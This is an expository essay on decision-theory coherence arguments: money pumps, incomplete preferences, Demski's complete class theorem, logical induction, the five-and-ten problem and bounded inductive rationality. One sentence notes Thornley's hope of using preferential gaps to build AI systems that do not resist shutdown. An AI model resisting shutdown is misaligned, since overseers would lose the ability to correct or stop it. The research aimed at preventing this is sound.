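Critics of backward reasoning object that it usually requires the agent to trust its own rationality even after it has chosen irrationally. This money pump doesn't rely on that assumption, because the rational first choice ends the game.

The outcome depends on how an agent treats its own later choices. A naive agent picks the best plan available without considering whether it will follow it. A sophisticated agent predicts what it will do later and adapts, as the professor did. A resolute agent makes a plan and carries it out, and an updateless agent chooses a policy from the standpoint it had before observing anything. A resolute professor would plan to refuse every offer, and would keep her post without paying anything.

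Gustafsson considers it irrational for her to stick to the plan, because at the last step she prefers the assistant post and would be acting against that preference. If she changes her preferences to suit the plan, they are no longer circular, which is what the argument was meant to achieve. If she starts to care about the plan for its own sake, she is letting a sunk cost influence her. These objections rely on the principle that an agent's choice should depend only on the outcomes it can still reach. Defenders of resolute choice reject that principle because they value a plan as a whole, including the branches that the agent never reaches. The money pump against circular preferences therefore still works on an agent that looks ahead, but not on one that can keep to a plan.

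### Incomplete preferences

Completeness is harder for defenders of money pumps to justify, because an agent can protect itself without ever acting against a preference. Demski defended the axiom on the grounds that an agent has to choose something. Elliott Thornley rejects this defence, and his *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) distinguishes two ways an agent can lack a preference between two things. If it is indifferent between two pots of ten dollar bills, adding a bill to either pot will make it prefer that pot. But someone who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album may still have none when a dollar is added to the egg. She has a preferential gap, which completeness rules out.

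AI safety researchers had often cited "coherence theorems" to show that an agent must maximize expected utility or risk pursuing a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if an available alternative is better in some way the agent cares about and worse in none. Thornley went through the theorems and found none that proves this claim. The VNM, Savage and Bolker theorems do not mention dominated strategies, and Dutch book arguments constrain only beliefs. Demski's 2017 theorem does not prove the claim either, because it assumes completeness.

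The money pump for completeness is weak. Someone who holds the egg may swap it for the album, and then swap the album for the egg minus a dollar, because she has no preference against either trade. She has lost a dollar, but her preferences didn't force her to make either trade. Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing an option you like less than one you have already turned down. Under this policy, she won't accept the egg minus a dollar after giving up the egg.

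He also proves that the policy never requires her to act against a preference, provided that her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee the trades. Suppose she turned down A and must now choose between B and C. If the policy ruled out B because it is worse than A, and she preferred B to C, she would have to act against that preference. But then C would also be worse than A, and with foresight she would have taken A in the first place.

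Gustafsson has a stronger pump, with four offers to someone who holds the egg:

1. Pay $1, keep the egg and stop.
2. Pay $2, keep the egg and stop.
3. Swap the egg for the album and stop.
4. Swap the egg for the album minus $1, or keep the egg.

At the fourth step she might do either. So if she refuses the album at the third step, she risks ending up with the album minus $1 and has no chance of anything she prefers to the album. A cautious agent therefore takes it. At the second step she might then either pay $2 or go on to the album. By the same reasoning, if she refuses the first offer, she risks paying $2 instead of $1 and gains no advantage, so she pays $1 for an egg she could have kept for free.

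Thornley's policy blocks this pump too. Once the agent has refused the album, she won't accept it minus a dollar, so she can safely refuse everything. Gustafsson discusses a similar policy and replies that departing from it at the fourth step would not be irrational. That may be right about what rationality requires, but Thornley is asking what a capable artificial agent will do. Such an agent can follow the policy whether or not rationality requires it, and has good reason to, because the policy protects it and has no downside.

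### Whether gaps waste opportunities

The main reply is that incomplete preferences are wasteful even if nobody exploits them. John Wentworth had once argued that such preferences were harmless, but he changed his mind. Wentworth and Lorell, in *Why Not Subagents?*, model an agent with gaps as two people who share a pizza and can each veto a swap. They value the toppings as follows:

| Topping | David | John |
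|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but David likes anchovy best and John likes it least. Suppose they have mushroom on half of their evenings and are offered anchovy in exchange. On the other half they have anchovy and are offered pepperoni. John vetoes the first swap and David vetoes the second, so David's average utility is 2 and John's is 1.5. If they agree in advance to allow both swaps, they have anchovy as often as before, but pepperoni replaces mushroom. David's average rises to 2.5 and John's to 2.

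If one kind of offer is more common than the other, they can randomly allow only some of those swaps, so that the amount of anchovy stays the same. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent with such gaps has an incentive to fill them and will end up maximizing a utility function. They present the argument as a sketch. In particular, their agent ignores the future when it trades but considers it when it makes the agreement.

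The loss comes from the further assumption that the pair refuse every swap they do not jointly prefer. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, drops this assumption and lets the agent compare whole plans. The agent may follow any acceptable plan that no other acceptable plan dominated at an earlier stage. In the pizza example, this rules out refusing both swaps but permits accepting either swap or both, since David and John disagree about which of these options is best. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never ends up with a dominated plan, even under uncertainty, and doesn't have to fill the gaps in its preferences.

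Thornley hopes to use preferential gaps to design AI systems that do not resist being shut down, so it matters whether the gaps last. Petersen compares the agent to a mule that cannot rank hay against water and sets off towards one of them. An observer can then predict where the mule will go, but its choice was arbitrary and gave it no new preference. A commenter on Petersen's post objected that the agent completes its preferences at the start. Both sides agree that an agent should avoid any plan that is worse by its own standards than another available plan. This requirement involves no bookie, and Demski had already turned to it in 2018.

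### Demski's change of mind

A year after proving his theorem, Demski (2018) concluded in *Complete Class* that the theorem rested on the wrong kind of argument. Dutch book arguments treat belief as willingness to bet, and money pump arguments treat preference as willingness to pay. Both justify rules for real decisions by what would happen in imaginary ones. He now thought that someone who cares only about consequences has no reason to change a real decision merely because it conflicts with a thought experiment.

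Demski still found betting arguments useful in practice. Asking people what they would bet can clarify what they believe, and a money pump can drain someone's time instead of money. A person who prefers strawberry ice cream to chocolate, chocolate to vanilla and vanilla to strawberry may dither until she gets no ice cream. But the argument assumes that she cannot take the consequences of dithering into account when she decides. Demski wanted an argument that would help an irrational agent by pointing to a better option, without anyone having to exploit the agent first.

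This change removes the reason to think an agent that will never meet the bookie should care about the 2017 theorem, though it does not refute the theorem.

### The complete class theorem

The replacement comes from statistics. Suppose there are finitely many worlds and finitely many actions, and that the agent knows how bad each action would be in each world. It may also make an observation before acting. A decision rule δ specifies what to do after each observation, and it may choose at random. The rule's risk in a world θ is its expected loss if θ is the actual world:

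R(θ, δ) = the average of L(θ, δ(x)) over the observations x that θ might produce.

For example, suppose getting wet is a loss of 10, carrying an umbrella is a loss of 1, and the forecast is right 80% of the time. The rule "take an umbrella if the forecast is rain" has a risk of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8 if it rains, and 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 if it doesn't. The agent can calculate these numbers without an opinion about how likely rain is.

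A rule is admissible if no other rule has at most the same risk in every world and a lower risk in at least one. The theorem connects this condition with probabilities over worlds, known as a prior:

- If a rule minimizes expected risk for a prior that gives every world a positive probability, it is admissible.
- If a rule is admissible, it minimizes expected risk for some prior.

The first part is easy, since any rule that did better in one world and no worse in the others would have a lower expected risk. Demski states the second part as an "if and only if", but he proves only one direction, and the other fails if the prior can give a world zero probability. For example, an agent certain of world one would be content with a payoff of 10 there and 0 in world two, even if it could have had 10 and 1.

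His main example shows how the second part works. Three actions have these payoffs, where higher is better:

| Action | World one | World two | Expected payoff if world one has probability p |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | 1 | 10 | 10 − 9p |
| second | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| third | 10 | 1 | 1 + 9p |
| even mix of first and third | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

The second action is not optimal under any prior, because either the first or the third always has an expected payoff of at least 5.5. Neither of them beats it in both worlds, but an even mix of the two does, so the second action is inadmissible. The mix is admissible, and it is optimal under the prior (½, ½), where the first action, the third and the mix all have an expected payoff of 5.5.

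In the general proof, each rule is a point whose coordinates are its payoffs in each world. Mixing two rules gives the points on the line segment between them, so the achievable points form a convex set, one without dents or holes. For any admissible rule, the points that would improve on it also form a convex set, and none of them is achievable. A flat surface, or hyperplane, can always separate two convex sets that do not overlap.

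In the example, this surface is the line on which the two payoffs add up to 11. The direction perpendicular to it weights the two worlds equally, so scaling the weights to add up to 1 gives (½, ½). The weights cannot be negative, or some improvements would lie on the wrong side of the surface. They therefore form a prior, and no achievable rule has a higher expected payoff under it than the admissible rule.

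Unlike the 2017 argument, this one compares only things the agent could actually do. It still does not determine a unique prior, because an agent that always takes the first action could have any prior that gives world one a probability of ½ or less.

### Taylor's counterexample

Demski originally stated that every admissible rule is best for a prior that gives every world a positive probability. In a comment on his post, the AI researcher Jessica Taylor gave a counterexample. An agent announces a probability p that a coin will land heads. It loses (1 − p)² if the coin lands heads and p² if it lands tails. Always announcing 0 is admissible, because any other announcement does worse if the coin lands tails. But an agent that gave heads any positive probability would expect to lose less by announcing that probability.

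Demski accepted the correction and weakened the theorem to "some prior". He suspected that his original version still held for finitely many actions, and it does. If the agent could announce only multiples of 10%, announcing 0 would be best for anyone who gave heads a probability below 5%. With finitely many actions, the set of achievable points has flat faces and sharp corners, so one can always tilt the separating surface to give every world some weight. Taylor's agent can announce any number, so the edge of the set is a smooth curve, and one cannot tilt the surface at the point where the agent announces 0. For infinite sets of actions, admissibility therefore allows an agent to give a possible world zero probability, which the 2017 theorem did not allow.

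### Describing a rule and producing it

Taylor's second criticism concerns what the theorem explains. The proof would also work if the "worlds" were people and the payoffs were what each person gets. A choice would then be admissible if no alternative made someone better off without making someone else worse off, and the prior would become a set of weights for the people. Demski used this to argue that a rational group must maximize a weighted sum of its members' utilities, a result similar to one by the economist John Harsanyi.

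Taylor replied that any such outcome can be described as maximizing a weighted sum, but the group need not have reached it that way. In Nash bargaining, for example, two people choose the outcome with the greatest product of their gains. If their gains x and y must satisfy x + 2y = 12, they choose (6, 3), which fits weights in the ratio 1 to 2. If the gains must instead satisfy 2x + y = 12, they choose (3, 6), and the ratio is 2 to 1. The weights depend on which gains are possible, and the two people didn't use them to choose. Taylor added that the same criticism applies to Bayesianism, and Demski basically agreed.

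An agent could treat two worlds as Nash bargaining treats two people. Each of its choices would be admissible, but its apparent prior would change from one problem to the next. If it faces two such problems and the payoffs add up, it can do worse in both worlds than it needed to. For example, it gets (6, 3) and (3, 6), a total of (9, 9), when it could have chosen (12, 0) and (0, 12), a total of (12, 12). Admissibility therefore requires a single prior, but only across decisions that the agent really faces and considers together. It does not require the agent to calculate with that prior.

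### What the theorem takes for granted

Without randomization, the second action in Demski's example would be admissible, though no prior recommends it. The theorem therefore assumes that agents can mix their actions with specified probabilities, which is awkward in an argument for why agents should have probabilities. Demski proposed treating the agent's coin as part of the world. He also sketched how Independence would then follow from admissibility, and how one could drop continuity by allowing infinite utilities.

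But once the coin is part of the world, the even mix is no longer better than the second action in every world. If heads means taking the first action, the mix yields only 1 in world one with heads, where the second action yields 2. The agent will consider the mix better only if it already treats heads and tails as equally important. So the agent's attitude to coins already contains some of the probability that the theorem was supposed to justify.

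The theorem also needs completeness, as Thornley points out. An agent with preferential gaps has no single number for how good an outcome is, so its rules cannot be plotted as points. Even comparing rules world by world becomes doubtful. Suppose one gamble gives the egg on heads and the album on tails, while another gives the album plus a dollar on heads and the egg plus a dollar on tails. Someone who cannot rank the egg against the album has no preference between the results on heads or on tails. Yet the second gamble gives her the same chances of strictly better prizes. Francis and Gustafsson, in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that she must prefer it, so comparing world by world is too permissive for agents like her. Lederman, in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, uses another puzzle about gambles to ask whether rationality requires complete preferences.

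For an embedded agent, the most serious problem is that the theorem compares rules while holding the world fixed. This brings back Savage's separation between states and acts, which Demski's 2017 theorem had avoided by using Jeffrey's propositions. In Broome's example of the twins, admissibility therefore rules out being nice. But if the twins always act alike, the choice is between both being nice and both being nasty, and both being nice is better. For this kind of reason, Scott Garrabrant, Demski's co-author on *Embedded Agency*, doubted that such arguments apply once one correctly accounts for what an agent controls.

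Demski thought bargaining might be an alternative. An agent that accepts every offer better than nothing tends to attract poor offers. One that refuses splits it considers unfair sometimes gives up a gain that would have harmed nobody, but its policy affects which offers other agents make.

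## Which coherence requirements suit an agent inside its world

Every argument so far, whether about bets or admissible rules, concerns an agent that has already worked out what follows from its beliefs. Demski built the foundation in *Generalizing Foundations of Decision Theory II* so that he could later weaken it for agents that haven't done this, using logical induction as his model.

### How logical induction weakens the Dutch book condition

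Ordinary probability theory does not allow uncertainty about mathematics. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues illustrate this with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows logically from every other claim, including 1 + 1 = 2. Whatever follows from a claim must be at least as probable as the claim itself, so if the digit is a 7, a coherent agent must be as sure of that as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

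In their theory, a reasoner posts a price for every sentence each day. The price is the reasoner's probability for the sentence, and a share in the sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true. Meanwhile, a slow deductive process publishes theorems. Traders are programs that buy and sell shares based on the prices. A trader is efficient if its computing time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n, though *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter version of the work, notes that this exact limit is not crucial.

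A trader exploits the reasoner if the trader's possible losses are limited and its possible gains are not. Suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the deductive process publishes the theorem on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5. By day 100 it has paid $50 for shares worth $100, and its profit keeps growing. A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody ever proves. Suppose it spends $5 on ten shares in one sentence at 20 cents each and ten in another at 30 cents each. Once the process proves that at least one of the two sentences is true, the shares are together worth at least $10.

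The logical induction criterion requires that no efficient trader can exploit the reasoner, meaning win without limit while risking only a fixed amount. A bookie who has computed a digit of pi can still win money from the reasoner, even a thousand times.

This is enough to make the prices behave like probabilities in the long run. If the price of a sentence kept swinging between two levels, a trader could buy low and sell high forever, so every price settles. If the settled prices of two incompatible sentences did not add up to the price of "one or the other", a trader could repeat the trade from Demski's additivity proof every day. The reasoner also learns to anticipate proofs. If a program can quickly write down a series of theorems that take longer and longer to prove, the reasoner's price for the nth theorem on day n approaches $1 as n grows, even if the proof will not appear for years.

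An embedded agent must also have beliefs about itself, which can lead to paradox. For example, a sentence might be true if and only if its own price is below 50 cents. Everyone should then buy it below 50 cents and sell it at 50 cents or above, so no price is stable. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid the paradox by requiring traders to change their orders gradually as prices change. A trader that buys at one price and sells at another must then do neither at some price in between, so a stable price exists.

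Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that meets the criterion for any deductive process, but they call it impractical. It uses resources inefficiently, and its guarantees hold only in the long run, so a reasoner could assign absurd probabilities for a million days and still satisfy the criterion. The theory also does not cover decisions.

### Garrabrant's objection

Scott Garrabrant, lead author of *Logical Induction*, was not optimistic about the plan. In a comment on Demski's first post, he divided decision theory into two parts. He thought the first, expected utility theory, was already well understood and that Demski was working on its details. The second, which he called naturalized decision theory, is about how an agent should choose when it is part of the world. He thought this part was much harder and that nobody understood it well.

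He took Demski to be arguing by analogy that, because weakening the Dutch book argument had turned probability theory into a theory of logical uncertainty, weakening the foundations of expected utility should lead to a naturalized decision theory. Garrabrant replied that Dutch books had not inspired logical induction and that the connection came afterwards, though he admitted that he did not really stand behind this point. Demski's own account of the history supports it, since he traces logical induction to attempts to approximate an idealized prior over mathematical claims.

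Garrabrant's more serious point was that naturalized decision theory is not what expected utility theory becomes when computation is limited. Logical uncertainty does relate to probability theory in that way, so it makes sense that a weaker Dutch book condition helped there. Even if Demski succeeded, he would have a theory of preferences over worlds that contain the agent. Garrabrant thought that combining expected utility with logical induction already came close to such a theory, and that even the full theory would be far from a solution.

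Demski answered that he, at least, did not understand expected utility well enough, because its foundations were less solid than he would like. He added that an explanation found afterwards can still be fruitful. In machine learning, for example, the theory that explained why one kind of classifier worked later produced other algorithms. He said he was not exactly hoping for a naturalized decision theory. His highest concrete hope was a decision theory for logically uncertain agents that is consistent over time and does not depend on how long the logical inductor runs. Running time matters because an agent that consults a logical inductor has to stop at some point and act, and which act looks best may depend on which day's prices it uses.

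This narrower aim survives Garrabrant's objection, but it also concedes much of it.

### The five-and-ten problem

Demski and Garrabrant later illustrated the harder part with a simple choice. An agent that cares only about money can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It knows its own program and the program of its world. Before acting, it looks for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

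If the agent searches for long enough, it always takes the $5, though one would expect it to find no such proof. This follows from Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic by which a statement is provable if one can prove that its provability implies its truth. Let P be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0".

1. Suppose P is provable. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.
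2. It gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
3. It does not take the $10. In logic, an "if" statement with a false condition is true, so the second half of P is true as well.
4. Therefore, if P is provable, it is true. The agent can prove this, so by Löb's theorem it can prove P.

The agent takes the $5 because it has proved that the $10 would get it nothing, and the proof works only because it takes the $5. P is true, so a bookie can't profit by betting against the agent's belief in it. No coherence requirement on beliefs, strong or weak, would correct this agent. This supports Garrabrant's view that limited computation is not the whole problem.

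Jeffrey's formula at least requires the agent to remain unsure of what it will do, but uncertainty alone does not solve the problem. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that almost always takes the left path. It would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, in which case it would be insane and things would go badly. The agent's low estimate for going right is well defined and coherent, but it is a bad reason to go left.

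An agent could instead try each act at random now and then to learn what happens. This works in many cases, but the results of an unpredictable act can differ from the results of a habit. Suppose someone applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read her character. A single random theft might go unpredicted and pay well, but the interviewer would notice a disposition to steal and not hire her.

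Garrabrant found that combining expected utility with logical induction leads to a similar problem. Suppose an agent choosing between $5 and $10 estimates the value of taking the $10 from the price of bets that are called off unless it does so. If a wealthy trader pushes that price too low, the agent takes the $5 and the bets are called off, so the trader never loses money on them and keeps its influence.

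### Bounded inductive rationality

Demski came to think that a standard of rationality should be one that limited agents can fully meet. An ideal they can only approximate may mislead them, because copying one part of the best policy without the rest can leave an agent worse off. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) proposes an attainable standard for decisions, and is the closest anyone has come to carrying out the 2017 plan.

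Their agent faces a long series of decisions. Each time it chooses an option, estimates its reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and then receives a reward. The theory says nothing about what the other options would have paid, so it needs no account of counterfactuals. It compares the agent with a set of hypotheses, which are programs that recommend an option and promise a reward for each decision. Usually the set contains every efficiently computable program of this kind. The agent is rational if it meets two conditions:

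- No overestimation: in the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
- Coverage: if a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must test it by following its recommendations. In those tests, the rewards must fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

Suppose one option always pays 0.6, and the other pays the value of a distant binary digit of pi, a different one each time. Under classical theory, the agent should compute the digit. Under the new criterion, the agent cannot keep rejecting a hypothesis that recommends the sure option and promises 0.6, because that promise is always kept. The agent's estimates must therefore be at least 0.6 from some point on, and to avoid overestimating, it must earn at least 0.6 on average. If it cannot predict the digits, betting on them earns only 0.5 on average, so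 it must take the sure option almost every time.

The same reasoning handles the five-and-ten problem when the choice recurs. Suppose the $10 is worth 1 and the $5 is worth 0.5. A hypothesis that recommends the $10 and promises 1 passes every test, so an agent that keeps taking the $5 violates the criterion. Under logical induction, a mistaken belief about an act can keep the agent from trying it and discovering the mistake. This criterion prevents that by requiring the agent to try the act.

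Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such agents exist by holding an auction for each decision. Every hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the limit of its wealth. The highest bidder pays its bid, chooses the option and keeps the reward. A hypothesis that promises too much loses its wealth, but small allowances let it bid again later. Each hypothesis's allowances add up to infinity over time, while the average amount paid out per decision shrinks to zero. The agent needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers.

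Expected value is then derived rather than assumed. If each decision includes a lottery whose expected reward an efficient program can compute, the agent's average reward will eventually be at least as high as the average of those expected rewards. This also holds for sequences that are fixed but look random to the agent, like the digits of pi. The result doesn't depend on the Independence axiom or an imagined bookie, because the agent is judged by the rewards it actually receives.

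When two such agents play a game against each other repeatedly, each eventually gets at least what it could guarantee itself with a single fixed act. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove a "folk theorem": for any pattern of play that gives both players more than this guarantee, some pair of rational agents will come arbitrarily close to that pattern. Suppose Broome's twins get 0.8 each if both are nice and 0.3 each if both are nasty, and if only one is nasty, that twin gets 1 and the other gets 0. Being nasty guarantees 0.3, so the twins can learn to always be nice, even though each cares only about the current round. But the criterion doesn't recommend cooperation, since it also permits them to settle into being nice together only 2% of the time and nasty otherwise, which gives them 0.31 each.

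The theory leaves out much of what Demski wanted in 2017. It takes rewards as given, so it does not explain why preferences should form a utility function. Its agents ignore how the present decision affects later ones, so it does not provide the consistency over time that he had named as his highest hope. Its guarantees hold only in the long run, so they are little help to an agent that faces a choice once. Oesterheld and colleagues also leave open whether one could strengthen the criterion to imply the kind of coherence that logical induction provides.

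### Utility over events

The classical idea that utility belongs to complete worlds also fits embedded agents badly. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), Demski criticized the view that an agent's utility is a computable function of the full physical state of the universe. On that view, if the universe consists of quarks and the agent cares about beauty, the utility function has to compute beauty from the state of the quarks. In the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, the agent can value events such as "the garden is beautiful" directly. The model need not contain complete worlds, because any event can be described in more detail.

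His main example is a button that the agent can press on any day. Pressing it is worth 10, and never pressing it is worth −10. No program can compute this utility from an infinite history. If the history contains a press, the program will eventually find it and output 10. If there is no press, the program can never output −10, because a press might still come the next day.

An agent can still have expectations about the button. Suppose it gives probability 0.1 to never pressing it and 0.9 × 2⁻ᵗ to pressing it on day t. Its expected utility at the start is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. After three days without a press, the original probability of a later press is 0.9 × 2⁻³ = 0.1125, and the original probability of never pressing is 0.1. The expected utility is then (1.125 − 1) / 0.2125, or about 0.59.

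| Days without a press | Probability of ever pressing | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 8.00 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 6.36 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 3.85 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 0.36 | −2.80 |

The agent only has to update its expectations each day, not evaluate a whole history. Since pressing the button is certain to be worth 10, the agent would press it at once.

Demski preferred a version based on logical induction, in which the agent may update its expectations however it likes as long as they are not too easy to exploit. But he saw that if waiting has some real benefit, such an agent could still put off pressing the button forever while always believing that it will press it eventually. Its beliefs would be coherent the whole time, because logical induction does not guarantee correct beliefs about questions that no program can settle.

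Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, agreed in a review that defining utility over physical states is a real problem, since an agent's understanding of physics can change. She thought the Jeffrey–Bolker framework offered at best a hint of a solution. A full solution would have to specify the language of the propositions and how observations change their desirability, and then prove that the resulting agent behaves well. She also denied that solving the problem requires giving up utility functions. Infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory that replaces ordinary expectations with a more cautious kind, addresses the problem while keeping utility functions, though it restricts what the agent can value.

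Kosoy was not convinced that anyone needs uncomputable utilities, and thought that researchers should understand the computable case first. She also showed that the button example depends on a convenient prior, and that with a different prior, valuing events can be just as hard as valuing worlds. Suppose someone picks a computer program at random, and the agent presses the button on day n if the program halts after n steps. The probability that the agent presses the button on any given day is easy to compute. But the probability that it ever presses the button is the probability that a random program ever halts, which no algorithm can compute.

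Demski later said that he had combined three separate points: that beliefs can apply directly to events, that utilities can too, and that uncomputable utilities then seem less strange. Kosoy's example counts only against the third point, about computability, and doesn't answer Demski's argument about the things agents have beliefs and values about.

### Building on logical induction

A 2026 research proposal, written under the mentorship of the AI researcher Richard Ngo, returns to logical induction as the basis for a theory of embedded agency and aims to derive actions and preferences from beliefs. An action is roughly something that happens because the agent believes it will, as when a robot's motors carry out whatever movement the robot predicts. A goal is a statement that the agent considers likely and that depends on such beliefs.

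Preferences might come from the order in which the algorithm considers its traders, since the early ones have more influence on prices. The proposal therefore treats an agent that keeps taking the $5 in the five-and-ten problem as preferring the $5. This removes the paradox but has a serious drawback. Demski wanted a standard by which an agent could recognize its own choices as mistakes, and such mistakes are hard to identify if the theory infers preferences from whatever the agent does. The author suggests that some wealthy trader would push towards the $10 if taking the $5 conflicted with the agent's other beliefs, but this correction doesn't happen in Garrabrant's example.

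The author acknowledges other difficulties. The definition of an action includes things that are intuitively not actions. If choice consists in uncertainty about one's own beliefs, a logical inductor loses its ability to choose as its beliefs settle. The criterion is also far too demanding, because the reasoner must guard against every efficient trader. It eventually has to know the nth digit of a random-looking number by day n if any trader has time to compute it, even where it would be sensible to treat each digit as equally likely. The algorithm has to run every trader repeatedly, and nobody knows a good way to approximate it. The author suggests protecting the reasoner only against simple traders, but has not yet found a principled way to do this.
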